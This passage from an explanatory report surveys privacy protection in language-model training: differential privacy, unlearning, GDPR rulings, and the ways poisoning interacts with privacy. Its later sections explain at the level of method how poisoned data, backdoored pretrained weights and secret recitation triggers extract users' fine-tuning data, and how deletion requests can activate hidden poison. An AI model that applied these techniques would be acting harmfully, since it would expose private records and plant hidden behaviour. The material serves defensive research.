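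Opting out keeps most of a user's own chats out of future training, but it does not protect people whom other users write about. For example, a user who pastes a friend's medical letter into an assistant decides for the friend whether the letter can be used for training.

Opting out also does not always shorten storage. According to Mireshghallah and Li, in autumn 2025 Anthropic kept conversations for up to ten years if the user had rated them, and prompts for up to two years if its safety software had flagged them. Google kept chats for three years once human reviewers had read them, even if the user deleted them. ChatGPT's temporary chats remained on OpenAI's servers for up to 30 days. Changes to how a company trains its models do not protect these logs.

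### Removing names and other identifiers

Before training, software can find names, phone numbers and addresses and replace them with placeholders. The model then cannot memorise the details that the software replaced, but it can still learn everything else in the record.

*Exploring the Empirical Privacy Landscape of Synthetic Data* (Zhao, Schwarzschild and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which OpenAI's Privacy Filter removed an invented patient's name, address and social security number from her medical record, but left her date of birth, age, sex, ethnicity, and long lists of illnesses and drugs. Someone who knew a woman's date of birth and that she had had heart bypass surgery could probably pick out such a record as hers.

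### Removing duplicates

A model is much more likely to reveal a detail that appears many times in its training data. Zhao and colleagues cite research in which removing duplicates substantially reduced extraction. They also cite evidence that approximate copies still lead to memorisation, so a developer has to look for near-duplicates too.

Even near-duplicate removal misses a private detail that recurs in otherwise different documents. Suppose two emails from the same person each contain 200 distinct word sequences and share only the ten in the signature. Their Jaccard similarity is 10/390, or under 3%, so the software keeps both emails, and the phone number in the signature appears twice in the training data. A few dozen such emails would repeat the number as often as the models in the experiment by Noor and colleagues needed to reveal most phone numbers and email addresses.

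### Differential privacy

Identifier and duplicate removal both depend on software recognising what is sensitive. *Differential privacy* instead limits the effect of every record, whatever it contains. Let $M$ be a training procedure that includes some randomness, and let $D$ and $D'$ be two datasets that differ in one record. The procedure is $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set $S$ of possible results,

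$$\Pr[M(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D') \in S] + \delta$$

When $\varepsilon$ is small, one record can hardly change the probability of any result. The tiny number $\delta$ allows for rare exceptions.

The limit on membership inference follows directly. Let $S$ contain all the trained models for which an attacker's test answers "member". If the record was in the data, the probability of landing in $S$ is the test's true positive rate (TPR). If it was not, the probability is the false positive rate (FPR). Therefore

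$$\text{TPR} \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\text{FPR} + \delta$$

This holds for any attack, however much the attacker knows. The table ignores $\delta$ and also shows how far the guarantee lets an employer's suspicion rise in the earlier example, where the employer starts with a 50% belief that someone attended an HIV clinic:

| ε | Highest TPR at an FPR of 0.1% | Highest belief after a positive test |
|---|---|---|
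| 0.5 | 0.16% | 62% |
| 1 | 0.27% | 73% |
| 2 | 0.74% | 88% |
| 5 | 14.8% | 99.3% |
| 8 | No limit (the formula gives 298%) | 99.97% |

At $\varepsilon = 8$ the bound is useless. Applying the definition with the two datasets swapped gives a second limit, but it still allows a true positive rate of 99.97%. Even at $\varepsilon = 5$, the guarantee allows a more revealing test than the real attack described earlier, which raised the employer's belief to 95% when used on a model without such a guarantee.

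Differential privacy also limits extraction of rare details. Suppose a model would produce a particular phone number with a probability of 1 in 10 billion if it had never seen it. With $\varepsilon = 2$ and $\delta = 1.1 \times 10^{-10}$, one record containing the number can raise this to at most

$$e^{2} \times 10^{-10} + 1.1 \times 10^{-10} \approx 8.5 \times 10^{-10}$$

or about 1 in 1.2 billion. The guarantee does not stop a model from repeating a famous quotation, or from guessing where someone lives from a photo, because it could do both without that person's record.

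### Private gradient descent

Developers usually achieve differential privacy with a modified form of gradient descent called DP-SGD, which Abadi and colleagues published in 2016. Each update has six steps:

1. Choose a batch at random, including every training example with the same small probability.
2. Compute the gradient $g_i$ for each example separately.
3. Shorten, or *clip*, any gradient longer than a fixed length $C$ to that length.
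4. Add up the clipped gradients, and add random noise with a standard deviation of $\sigma C$ to the total for each weight.
5. Divide by the expected batch size $B$ and move the weights as usual.
6. Add the privacy cost of the update to a running total, and stop before the total exceeds the chosen $\varepsilon$.

The update therefore uses

$$\tilde g = \frac{1}{B}\left(\sum_i g_i \min\left(1, \frac{C}{\lVert g_i \rVert}\right) + \text{noise}\right)$$

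Clipping ensures that one example can change the sum by at most $C$, and the noise hides a change of that size. Random batches help because an attacker does not know which updates used the example.

Keeping the total in step 6 requires some care. If each of 100,000 updates had a cost of $\varepsilon_0 = 0.001$, simple addition would give a total of 100, which guarantees nothing. But the noise in different updates is independent and partly cancels out, so a standard theorem gives a much lower total:

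$$\varepsilon_0\sqrt{2T\ln(1/\delta)} + T\varepsilon_0\,(e^{\varepsilon_0}-1) \approx 2.2$$

for $T = 100{,}000$ and $\delta = 10^{-10}$. Modern accounting software gives tighter totals still.

Clipping alone does not reliably prevent leakage. Noor and colleagues fine-tuned four models with clipping but no noise. At ten repetitions, clipping cut the share of personal details that Llama 3.2 1B revealed from 64.4% to almost nothing, but at 50 repetitions the model revealed all of them. Gemma 3 1B revealed more at 50 repetitions with clipping (83.3%) than without it (61.7%). When the researchers added noise for $\varepsilon = 5$, none of the four models revealed any of the details.

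### What counts as one record

The guarantee depends on what the developer counts as a record. Google's VaultGemma, a language model with 1 billion weights, was the largest open model Google knew of in 2025 that was pretrained entirely with differential privacy. *VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025) reports a guarantee of $\varepsilon \le 2$ for each sequence of 1,024 tokens. Long documents fill several sequences, and the training mixture could include the same document up to seven times, with each copy counted separately. For $k$ records together, $\varepsilon$ becomes $k\varepsilon$. Seven copies of a sequence therefore have a guarantee of only $\varepsilon = 14$, where $e^{\varepsilon}$ is about 1.2 million.

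Sinha and McKenna (2025) explain in Google's announcement of VaultGemma that the model essentially does not learn a fact that appeared in a single training sequence, but can generally supply one that appeared in many. They add that it is better to protect all of a user's data together when the developer knows which data belongs to whom. *Mind the Privacy Unit!* (2024) tests user-level protection in fine-tuning and notes that earlier work usually protected single records. A company that trains on chats should protect each user's data as a whole, since people often mention the same illness or address in many conversations.

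User-level protection does not cover a fact that many people repeat. If 20 relatives discuss a patient's diagnosis with an assistant, the guarantee covers each relative's chats but not the diagnosis.

Repeated details can be safer in practice than their formal guarantee implies. Noor and colleagues protected single examples at $\varepsilon = 5$, so a detail with 50 copies had a formal guarantee of only $\varepsilon = 250$. Yet they extracted nothing in 9,600 tests, and ten random attempts at each detail also failed. Results at $\varepsilon = 3$ and $\varepsilon = 8$ were much the same. These tests covered only known attacks on models with 1 to 2 billion weights, so they don't replace a stronger formal guarantee.

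Private pretraining also protects only the pretraining data. VaultGemma was pretrained privately, but it still output repeated personal details after Noor and colleagues fine-tuned it on them without privacy protection. Private fine-tuning does not remove what a model memorised during pretraining.

### The cost in computing and quality

The noise in DP-SGD affects every weight, so larger models receive more of it in total. VaultGemma's noise level was $\sigma = 0.614$, and its batches contained about 518,000 sequences. Across a billion weights, the noise in the averaged gradient had a length of about

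$$\frac{0.614\,C \times \sqrt{10^9}}{518{,}000} \approx 0.04\,C$$

With a batch of 1,000 sequences, the noise would have had a length of $19C$, far more than the average of the clipped gradients, whose length is at most about $C$. Sinha and McKenna therefore recommend a much smaller model and much larger batches than a developer would otherwise use.

Training with large batches takes a lot of computing. VaultGemma processed about 53 trillion tokens in 100,000 updates on 2,048 chips, roughly four passes through its 13 trillion tokens of data. That took about $3.2 \times 10^{23}$ operations, assuming six per weight for each token. Souly and colleagues' largest model had 13 times as many weights but needed a sixteenth as much computing.

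The resulting model is also weaker than others of its size. The first three rows of the table come from Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues. The other two come from *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026), in which Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues asked the models to write encyclopedia articles and used software to check each statement against Wikipedia.

| Test | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B, not private | GPT-2 1.5B, from 2019 |
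|---|---|---|---|
| Easy science questions | 51.8% | 71.3% | 51.1% |
| Choosing how a passage continues | 39.1% | 61.0% | 47.9% |
| Trivia questions | 11.2% | 39.8% | 6.0% |
| Correct statements in articles about AI | 43.2% | 51.9% | 27.7% |
| Correct statements in articles about science | 39.5% | 50.4% | 39.1% |

Google describes VaultGemma as comparable to ordinary models from about five years earlier. That is fair overall, though VaultGemma is much worse than GPT-2 at continuing passages. Its result on the science articles is worse than it looks, because it had probably trained on them, while GPT-2 predates them all.

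Google found no memorised text in VaultGemma when it ran the standard extraction test on about a million training samples. The model never completed a passage, even approximately, whereas all the other Gemma models reproduced some. VaultGemma's privacy guarantee does not cover its vocabulary, which Google built without differential privacy. Rare phrases in a vocabulary can reveal something about the data used to build it.

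Private fine-tuning also reduces accuracy. In Noor and colleagues' experiment at $\varepsilon = 5$, Llama 3.2 1B's accuracy at judging whether one sentence follows from another fell from 78.8% to 47.4%. Gemma 2 2B's accuracy fell less, from 86.5% to 73.8%.

Ramesh and colleagues found that private training can also make a model state falsehoods. They fine-tuned GPT-J, an open model, on articles about AI written after its pretraining data ended. After fine-tuning without privacy, 37.7% of its statements about these subjects were correct. After private fine-tuning at $\varepsilon = 8$, 31.6% were correct, no better than the 32.9% before fine-tuning. The noise appears to spread probability over more possible next words, including wrong ones. The automatic checker's ratings often differed from those of human reviewers, but the reviewers also found more unsupported statements from a privately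 trained model.

A further test measured how often a fact must appear before a model trained with differential privacy learns it. Without differential privacy, GPT-2 learned invented facts that appeared once in each pass through the data. At $\varepsilon = 30$ it needed 60 appearances per pass. At $\varepsilon = 13$ or below it learned none of them, even after 900 appearances over 15 passes. Training on more data in larger batches would lower these thresholds because the noise would have less effect, but a hospital's dataset may be too small for that.

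Google has gone further with private fine-tuning than with private pretraining. According to *JAX-Privacy* (2026), which describes Google's software for private training, the company has privately fine-tuned models with several billion weights on thousands of machines. As of December 2026, VaultGemma, which was pretrained entirely with differential privacy, seems to have no larger successor.

### Identifier removal, synthetic data and private training compared

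A developer can replace private training records with *synthetic data*, new records that a model writes to resemble them. Zhao and colleagues compared this approach with identifier removal and private training in October 2026, using 5,000 invented patient records. They added 100 canaries, each a record in the same style that ended with a made-up drug name such as "Mabsartinib". They split the canaries into five groups of 20 and inserted each canary 1, 4, 16, 32 or 64 times, depending on its group, for a total of 7,340 training records.

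They then fine-tuned two open models on different versions of the data. For the synthetic versions, a language model rewrote every record, following either a plain instruction to keep all the medical facts or a *privacy-aware* instruction to replace anything rare or distinctive with plausible invented details. Another method, Goldfish, left the records unchanged but excluded about a quarter of the tokens from the loss.

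To measure leakage, the researchers gave each model the text of a canary up to the drug name and ranked the true name against 6,300 similar invented names. *Exposure* is $\log_2(6{,}301/\text{rank})$, which is 12.62 if the true name ranks first and averages about 1.44 for random guessing.

| Training | Exposure, Qwen3.5-4B | True name first | Exposure, gpt-oss-20b | True name first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
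| None | 1.49 | 0% | 1.39 | 0% |
| On the original records | 12.22 | 86% | 10.98 | 73% |
| Identifiers removed | 12.16 | 87% | 10.76 | 68% |
| Goldfish | 10.38 | 53% | 8.90 | 37% |
| Plain rewriting by GPT-5.5 | 6.86 | 12% | 4.46 | 4% |
| Privacy-aware rewriting by Qwen3.5-4B | 6.94 | 24% | 4.03 | 6% |
| Privacy-aware rewriting by GPT-5.5 | 2.21 | 5% | 1.71 | 1% |
| Private training, ε = 8 | 1.74 | 0% | 1.56 | 0% |

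Removing identifiers made almost no difference. The test was harsh because the secret was a drug name, while the filter looks for names, addresses and account numbers. The result shows that a model can learn a patient's treatment from a record without a name on it, though the filter may still protect phone numbers.

Private training leaked the least. When trained on the original records, Qwen3.5-4B produced a drug name in 16% of attempts if the name had appeared once in the training data, and in 99% if it had appeared 64 times. After private training, the chance was below 1 in 100 billion for every number of copies tested. Leakage was again far below the limit set by the formal guarantee, which at $\varepsilon = 8$ permits almost any amount.

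However, the privately trained models predicted unseen records less accurately than most of the others, while the models trained on privacy-aware rewrites came close to those trained on the originals. Zhao and colleagues conclude that privacy-aware rewriting offers the best balance, which is reasonable for a developer who can tolerate an occasional leak. Most canaries were as safe as under private training, but the rewriter missed a few, and Qwen3.5-4B produced one of the missed drug names in 0.5% of attempts. A weaker rewriter missed many more canaries.

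The quality tests also favoured rewriting, because they measured predictions about typical patients. In one published example, GPT-5.5 changed the patient's age from 29 to 42 and replaced her bypass operation with a different heart procedure. A hospital that wants its model to learn about rare drugs or unusual cases would lose the details it needs. It would also have to run the original records through the rewriting model, which for GPT-5.5 means sending them to OpenAI.

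Inspecting the rewritten text can only partly replace testing the trained model. When GPT-5.6 Sol rated the rewrites, its privacy scores correlated closely with measured leakage (0.89), but text it rated higher for quality tended to produce worse models (−0.64).

### Output filters

An output filter checks an answer before the user receives it and blocks passages that match training text or look like personal data. It can stop a model from accidentally outputting someone's address, and makes training text harder to extract word for word through the company's own service.

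An output filter leaves private information in the model's weights, so anyone who obtains the weights can switch the filter off. Research that Zhao and colleagues cite found that training information could remain recoverable even when a model could not reproduce it exactly. For example, a model might paraphrase or translate a diagnosis. A filter that blocks only training text can even help with membership inference, because a block confirms that the text was in the training data.

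### Deleting data from a trained model

A developer can't delete a record from a trained model as they would delete a row from a database, because each training example changes many weights slightly and every later update starts from the changed weights. To be certain of removing a record's influence, the developer has to go back to a version of the model saved before the record was used and repeat the rest of the training without it. If the record was in the first batches, the developer has to restart training from the beginning.

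Splitting the data among many submodels, as in the voting defence against poisoning, would mean that deleting a record takes less computation, since only one submodel would have learned from it. It would also cause the same loss of accuracy as in that defence.

*Approximate unlearning* is meant to produce a model close to the retrained one with much less computation. One method estimates how the weights would have differed without the deleted example, using the same influence formula that helps trace a behaviour to its source, and adjusts them accordingly. Another takes gradient steps that raise the loss on the deleted text, so that the model becomes less likely to produce it. These steps can go too far and make the text abnormally improbable, which reveals that someone tried to remove it.

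Raising the loss may also suppress the text without removing it. Anyone able to fine-tune the model might then bring it back, as Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues did with books that ordinary post-training had hidden. The term "unlearning" can mislead, as the title of Cooper, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025), *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, suggests.

#### Checking whether a model has forgotten

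Membership inference is one of the most common ways to test unlearning, but Tu, Hu and Ma (2025), in *A Reliable Cryptographic Framework for Empirical Machine Unlearning Evaluation*, point out several pitfalls in the existing measures. A low membership score is also weak evidence that nobody can extract the text, since these scores were poor predictors of extraction in Noor and colleagues' experiment.

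Newer tests compare the behaviour of two models directly. *New framework for auditing machine unlearning* (Ribero, 2026) describes Google's statistical test of whether two sets of observations, such as the outputs of an unlearned model and a retrained one, come from different distributions. Nachez, in *Machine unlearning*, writes that the test needed a few thousand samples in one privacy audit where an older tool could have needed millions, but that Google has not yet validated it on large language models. The auditor in *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms* (Sarmasarkar, 2026) can show that an unlearning claim is false, and its tests used small photographs and text by Shakespeare. A model that passes such an audit may still retain information that the audit failed to detect.

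#### Repeated retraining

Each time a company retrains a model from scratch, it can honour deletion requests by leaving the deleted records out of the training data. If it continues training from the old weights instead, the records' influence carries over, although it usually fades. The company also has to check any training data that an older model generated, since that text can pass deleted details on to the new version.

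Access to several versions of a model also gives an attacker more information. Banaei and colleagues' membership tests worked much better when they could compare the model with an otherwise identical one that had never seen the inserted documents. Someone who keeps copies of a model from before and after a deletion can make a similar comparison, and the deletion may draw attention to the record.

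Differential privacy also weakens when models are repeatedly trained on the same data. If a company trains a new model every month on the same chats, each with $\varepsilon = 1$, the guarantee for a year's 12 models together is only $\varepsilon = 12$. Using each chat to train only one model would keep it at 1, but would leave less data for each model. Private training does make deletion less urgent, because the model already behaves almost as if any one record had been absent.

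### What data protection law requires

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right to have a company erase their personal data in some cases, such as when they withdraw consent or the company had no legal basis for using the data. Deleting the data from chat logs and training files is technically simple. The company may also have to change a trained model, depending largely on whether the model itself contains personal data.

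Ireland's regulator asked the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national regulators, whether a model trained on personal data counts as anonymous. The EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) says that such a model is not automatically anonymous and that regulators have to decide case by case. For a model to count as anonymous, the likelihood of extracting personal data from its weights, or of obtaining it through queries, must be insignificant for every person in the training data. Regulators must consider all the means that someone is reasonably likely to use to get the data, so a model with public weights needs stronger evidence than one that only a company's employees can access.

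The opinion lists differential privacy among the measures that count in a developer's favour, but no single measure is decisive. Successful tests against known attacks are evidence only of resistance to those attacks. The risk must be insignificant for *every* person, which is a demanding standard because an average can hide a single serious leak, like the one drug name in Zhao and colleagues' experiment. Even VaultGemma might not qualify, since it can state facts that appeared in many sequences, and some of those facts are presumably about living people.

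Developers have a strong incentive to prove that their models are anonymous. If a company trained a model unlawfully but can show that it is now anonymous, the EDPB considers that the GDPR does not apply to running the model and that the unlawful training does not affect its later use. If personal data remains in the model, regulators judge the consequences case by case, and another company that deploys the model should have checked whether the developer broke the law.

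The EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026) propose three tests for data in general. Data is safely anonymous if nobody can isolate one person's record, link that record to other data about the person, or infer facts about the person from the data. A detailed medical record with only the name and address removed would probably fail the isolation test and need further analysis. The guidelines are a draft that was open for consultation until 30 October 2026 (Ravia and Hammer, *EDPB Adopts Landmark Guidelines on Anonymization and Web Scraping for Generative AI*, 2026).

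According to McCann FitzGerald's *Signposts From Luxembourg* (2026), the EU's Court of Justice held in EDPS v SRB (September 2025) that data with names replaced by codes may be personal for the organisation that holds the key but anonymous for a recipient who cannot identify anyone. A hospital might therefore be able to give coded records to an independent research institute as anonymous data. If the institute only processes the records on the hospital's behalf, however, the draft guidelines treat them as personal data for both.

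#### Recent decisions

Regulators have so far acted more on privacy notices and objections than on the contents of models. Italy's regulator ruled against the chatbot service Character.AI in July 2026, partly because its privacy policy said that user data "may be used to train and improve" its models. Mondaq's *When AI Meets Children* explains that the company had not yet begun training on Italian users' conversations, but that these users could reasonably have concluded it had.

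Ireland supervises many of the largest AI companies because they have their European headquarters there. Legal 500's *The Data Protection Commission’s 2026 AI Insight Report* (2026) reports that the Irish regulator found Meta's 2024 notices about training on user data confusing and its objection form difficult to use. Meta paused its plans and began the training a year later. Of the roughly 180 AI products the regulator examined between 2021 and 2025, 95% launched without the regulator delaying them. It does not certify products, but according to A&O Shearman's *Irish Supervisory Authority DPC Publishes AI Insights Report* (2026), it expects companies to contact it at least eight weeks before launch and thinks a new model will probably require a formal assessment of its risks to people's data.

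A company ordered to delete data may be unable to remove it from models already trained on it. Mireshghallah and Li report that X had to delete European users' data that it had unlawfully processed for its assistant Grok between May and August 2024, but that any of this data already used in training cannot be removed from Grok's models.

The EU may soon loosen its rules on training AI with personal data. On 21 October 2026, the Council of the EU, which represents the member states, backed a GDPR amendment under which companies would generally have a legitimate interest in processing personal data for AI and would not need consent. The Paypers' *EU Council backs GDPR change on AI data use* relies on an account by noyb, a privacy group whose founder opposes the change. People would keep the right to object. The amendment is not yet law, and the European Parliament still has to adopt its position.

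## How poisoning and privacy affect each other

Most attackers who poison training data want to change what a model does. Some want it to reveal other people's records, and a few well-chosen training examples can help them do that. Protecting those records can make poisoned examples harder to find.

### Poison that exposes someone else's record

*Truth Serum* (Tramèr, Shokri and colleagues, 2022) gave the first full demonstration. In its simplest attack, the attacker has a picture and wants to know whether a victim contributed it to the training data. The attacker needs poison that makes the victim's copy affect the model as much as possible. Adding more copies with the right label would not help, because the model would then memorise the picture whether or not the victim had contributed it.

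A simple example of this is a classifier that labels a picture by a majority vote of the five most similar training examples. To test whether the training data contains a victim's picture of a ship, the attacker adds four copies of it, two labelled "ship" and two "truck", and a slightly altered copy labelled "truck". If the victim's picture is in the data, it and the four exact copies are the five closest examples, and "ship" wins by three to two. Otherwise the altered copy takes the fifth place and "truck" wins.

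Mislabelled copies have a similar effect on neural networks, although these do not classify by vote. Training on the copies pushes the model towards the wrong label, so the victim's correctly labelled picture becomes an outlier with a strong influence on the model. Without poison, the model was at least 99.98% confident that one picture showed a ship, whether or not that picture was in its training data. With 16 mislabelled copies, its confidence was between 0.4% and 28.5% if it had trained on the original and at most 2.4% if it had not.

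| Attack | Without poison | With poison |
|---|---|---|
| Membership of an image, true positive rate | 7% | 59% (8 copies) |
| The same, for the 5% of images hardest to detect | 0.1% | 43% (4 copies) |
| A person's gender in survey data, true positive rate | 1% | 30% (16 copies) |
| A six-digit number in text, median number of guesses | 9,018 | 230 (64 insertions) |

The true positive rates are measured at a false positive rate of 0.1%. The second row is the most worrying because membership inference normally works best on unusual records, and here it also worked on ordinary ones. The last row assumes a strong attacker who could choose the text before the secret number and train similar models for comparison. An attacker who knew that text but could not choose it reduced the number of guesses needed by a factor of only about 3.5.

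Unlike these attackers, who had to know most of the record already, the attacker in *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* knows only the subject of the training data. The attacker contributes ordinary questions with answers, and pairs each question with a second example in which a user asks for a question on that topic and the assistant supplies it. The model learns to respond to such requests with questions from its training data, including questions that other people contributed. In one model, fifty poisoned examples among about 5,000 raised the share of questions that the attacker could extract nearly word for word from 2.4% to 8.8%. The attack was weaker when the attacker could only chat with an assistant and had to let it write the examples. The data consisted of public maths and coding problems, so the experiment does not show how easily medical or personal questions would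 leak.

### Pretrained models altered to capture data

Many companies download a pretrained model and fine-tune it on their own records. The model's supplier can prepare it to capture those records during fine-tuning, without adding anything to the company's data.

Feng and Tramèr (2024), in *Privacy Backdoors*, built "data traps" into a model's weights. A trap is a unit that computes $w \cdot x + b$ from an input $x$ and stays inactive unless the result is positive. If $g$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the unit's output, one training step changes its weights by

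$$\Delta w = -\eta\, g\, x, \qquad \Delta b = -\eta\, g$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate. Dividing $\Delta w$ by $\Delta b$ gives $x$, the private example. If a patient's data is (0.3, 0.8) and $\eta g = 5$, the weights change by (−1.5, −4) and $b$ by −5, and the division returns (0.3, 0.8). The attacker designs the trap so that this large step also switches it off, which keeps later examples from overwriting the first.

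Feng and Tramèr reconstructed dozens of training examples from the fine-tuned weights of image and text classifiers. The traps made the models less accurate, which a careful company might notice. An attacker who can only query the finished model can use a simpler trap to find out with certainty whether a chosen record was in the training data.

In a paper also titled *Privacy Backdoors*, Wen, Marchyok and colleagues (2024) used ordinary training to prepare the model. They made language models memorise a list of target records before release. Fine-tuning refreshes the model's memory of the records that are in the company's data, while the others fade. On hospital records, this raised the true positive rate of a membership test from 2.4% to 93.3%, at a false positive rate of 1%. Suppose again that an employer thinks there is a 50% chance that someone attended a clinic. With an unaltered model,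 a negative test leaves this at almost 50%. With the altered one, it falls to

$$\frac{0.067}{0.067 + 0.99} \approx 6\%$$

so the test now tells the employer something about everyone on the list. The attacker needs to have the target records beforehand, though the attack also exposed similar records that were not on the list. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) cautions that the experiments used small models and may not carry over to large ones.

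Larger models did leak more in another attack. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Be Careful When Fine-tuning On Open-Source LLMs*, trained open models to recite users' questions from their training data when given a secret instruction. The models still did this after a customer fine-tuned them on new data, and the models' supplier could recover up to 76.3% of the customer's 5,000 training questions word for word. In one comparison, an altered model revealed 39.6% and an unaltered one 9.1%. The attack relies on the customer training the model to predict the questions as well as the answers, which is the default in some popular software. Training only on the answers should therefore weaken the attack. Doing so reduced leakage in the crowdsourcing experiment, though poisoning still usually increased it.

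### How far differential privacy limits poisoning

Differential privacy limits how much one record can change the results of training, and it holds for any dataset, including a poisoned one. An attacker therefore cannot use poison to push the leakage of a record above the formal limit, but can push it close. When Feng and Tramèr altered a model before private training, the leakage nearly matched the theoretical maximum. Leakage is usually far lower in ordinary tests, which has encouraged developers to accept values of $\varepsilon$ above 8, but such values are unsafe if developers do not trust the supplier of the model.

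*Loss Landscape Poisoning* (Al Mamun, Doan and colleagues, 2026) reports an attack that gets around private training. The attackers add decoy records that resemble the target record but contain other values. These decoys make the model treat those other values as unlikely, so the true value stands out. Private training stopped the model from writing out the true value, but the attackers could still identify it by measuring the model's loss on a list of candidates.

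The attack cannot break the differential privacy guarantee, which holds against any attack, but a guarantee of $\varepsilon = 8$ is weak when the attacker has a short list of candidates for the secret. Suppose the secret is a random number that appears in one record. Ignoring $\delta$, an attacker who has to consider every nine-digit number has at most about a 1 in 335,000 chance of guessing it. With a list of 1,000 equally likely candidates, the limit is about 75%. The attack is a good reason to choose a smaller $\varepsilon$ and to avoid returning exact probabilities to users.

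The guarantee also limits how much poison can change a model's behaviour, as Ma, Zhu and Hsu (2019), in *Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners*, proved. Let $p$ be the probability that training on clean data happens to produce a model that does what the attacker wants. As with several copies of one record, $\varepsilon$ becomes $k\varepsilon$ when the attacker changes $k$ records. Ignoring $\delta$, the probability is then at most

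$$e^{k\varepsilon}\, p$$

| Records changed | Factor at ε = 0.05 | Factor at ε = 1 | Factor at ε = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.05 | 2.7 | 2,981 |
| 10 | 1.6 | 22,026 | about 10³⁴ |
| 250 | about 268,000 | about 10¹⁰⁸ | about 10⁸⁶⁸ |

Suppose $p$ is 1 in a million and the attacker wants an even chance of success. The bound rules this out as long as

$$k < \frac{\ln 500{,}000}{\varepsilon} \approx \frac{13.1}{\varepsilon}$$

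At $\varepsilon = 1$, the guarantee protects the developer against at most 13 poisoned records. Even if $p$ were 1 in a trillion, it would cover only 27. Covering the 250 documents in Souly and colleagues' experiments would require an $\varepsilon$ of about 0.05, far stricter than VaultGemma's 2.

Differential privacy therefore defends against someone who controls a few records, but the formula gives no useful guarantee against someone who controls hundreds. Developers can strengthen this defence by protecting each user's data as a single unit. One person who submits 100 poisoned ratings then counts as one change, but a group with 100 accounts still counts as 100. Repeated training on the same data weakens both this protection and privacy. After 12 updates at $\varepsilon = 1$ each, the limit on a single poisoned record's effect rises from a factor of 2.7 to $e^{12}$, or about 163,000.

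An attack may fail even when the guarantee no longer covers it. In Ma and colleagues' experiments, private training resisted poison better than the bound requires. A likely reason, described by Goldblum and colleagues, is that poisoned examples tend to have large gradients in unusual directions, and clipping and noise counteract both. But *Does Differential Privacy Prevent Backdoor Attacks in Practice?* (2023) reports mixed results from earlier work, including some protection against certain kinds of poison but little against backdoors. Developers who rely on this effect should test it against the attack that concerns them.

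The bound is also useful for checking privacy software, as in *Auditing Differentially Private Machine Learning* (2020). If four poisoned records raise the chance of some result from 1% to 50%, then, again ignoring $\delta$, the true $\varepsilon$ must be at least $\ln(50)/4 \approx 0.98$, so software with a stated $\varepsilon$ of 0.5 has a fault.

### Inspecting data that should stay private

Finding poison usually requires reading the training data, and a company can trace it after an attack only if it has kept that data. A company that deletes chats after 30 days has less for a thief to steal, but cannot examine them if a backdoor is discovered a year later. Even with the data, finding only some of the poison may not be enough. *Potion* (Schoepf, 2024) reports that retraining without the identified examples undid only 40.68% of the poisoning, because the undiscovered examples reintroduced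 the trigger. A method that altered the trained model instead undid 93.72%.

Some systems prevent inspection of the training data by design. In *federated learning*, each participant trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends only the changed weights to a server, which averages them. *Secure multiparty computation* uses cryptography to train on several parties' data without revealing it to anyone. Under both methods, each participant still chooses its own training data. Tramèr and colleagues point out that the cryptographic guarantee covers only the training process, so an attacker who follows that process can still make the finished model leak more through its choice of data.

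Suppose ten hospitals train a shared diagnostic model, each with 10,000 records that the others may not see. An intruder at one hospital wants to know whether a certain person is a patient at another. There are three common proposals for catching the intruder without reading records.

**Aggregate statistics.** Each hospital could publish totals, such as the share of its patients with each diagnosis. These would quickly expose crude attacks like one tested by Tramèr and colleagues. In their experiment, which could represent two hospitals, one party gave all its examples the same label, which made the other party's records much easier to identify. But in a sample of 10,000 patients, eight mislabelled records would change a diagnosis rate by at most 0.08 percentage points, while chance alone moves a true rate of 12% by about 0.3 points from one sample to the next. The intruder could also falsify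 the totals. *Defense against Poisoning Attacks under Shuffle-DP* (Wang et al., 2026) studies private statistics that allow for corrupted participants, using a publicly known upper limit on how many there are.

Software could check the records inside each hospital and report only its conclusions. It might well catch the eight copies of one record that Tramèr and colleagues used, because they made no attempt to hide them. Subtler poison is harder to detect. In the crowdsourcing experiment, the best detector found 39% of the poisoned examples, and 63% of the examples it flagged were harmless. A language model acting as judge found 4% of the poisoned examples. A filter for unusual records would also tend to remove the records of patients with rare diseases, and an intruder who controls the hospital's computers may be able to switch the filter off. Wen and colleagues cite research showing that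 data filters can themselves help attackers with membership inference.

The server could cap each hospital's influence. This works well for a service with millions of users, but with ten hospitals an equal share is already 10%. Al Mamun and colleagues' server weighted participants by how much data they had, and a single malicious one still recovered up to 100% of the secrets in language models. Applying differential privacy to whole hospitals would limit the intruder much more, but the noise would have to hide a tenth of the data. At VaultGemma's noise level, the noise vector in the average update would be about 60 times as long as the largest possible signal, even for a model with a million weights.

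None of these is enough alone. The hospitals' best option is probably to train with differential privacy for each patient, which protects patients even from a dishonest partner, and to test every new version of the model on cases that doctors have checked and patients have agreed to share. The intruder could still plant an error that those cases do not cover. If the hospitals cannot accept that risk, they need someone with legal authority to read the records.

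### Poison that a deletion request activates

Attackers can also exploit a right to delete data. *Hidden Poison* (Di, Douglas and colleagues, 2022) describes an attacker who adds poison together with *camouflage*, examples that cancel the poison's effect. The model behaves normally until the company deletes the camouflage at the attacker's request.

The toy spam filter with a rare marker shows how this works. Typical spam scores +1, and the filter blocks anything above zero. The attacker adds one spam message with the marker, labelled legitimate, and two more with the marker, correctly labelled as spam. The filter fits their average label, so marked spam scores

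$$\frac{-1 + 1 + 1}{3} \approx 0.33$$

and the filter blocks it. If the company deletes the two correctly labelled messages and retrains, marked spam scores −1 and gets through. The company has done exactly what the law may require, and the more completely it removes the messages' influence, the better the attack works.

*Hidden Poison* demonstrates this on image classifiers that misclassify one chosen picture after the deletion. *ReVeil* (2025) extends it to backdoors that an ordinary user can plant without access to the model. Checks before release find little because the backdoor is still dormant. *Benign on Label, Malicious by Design* (2026) describes a version in which the poison also has correct labels, so checking labels would not help.

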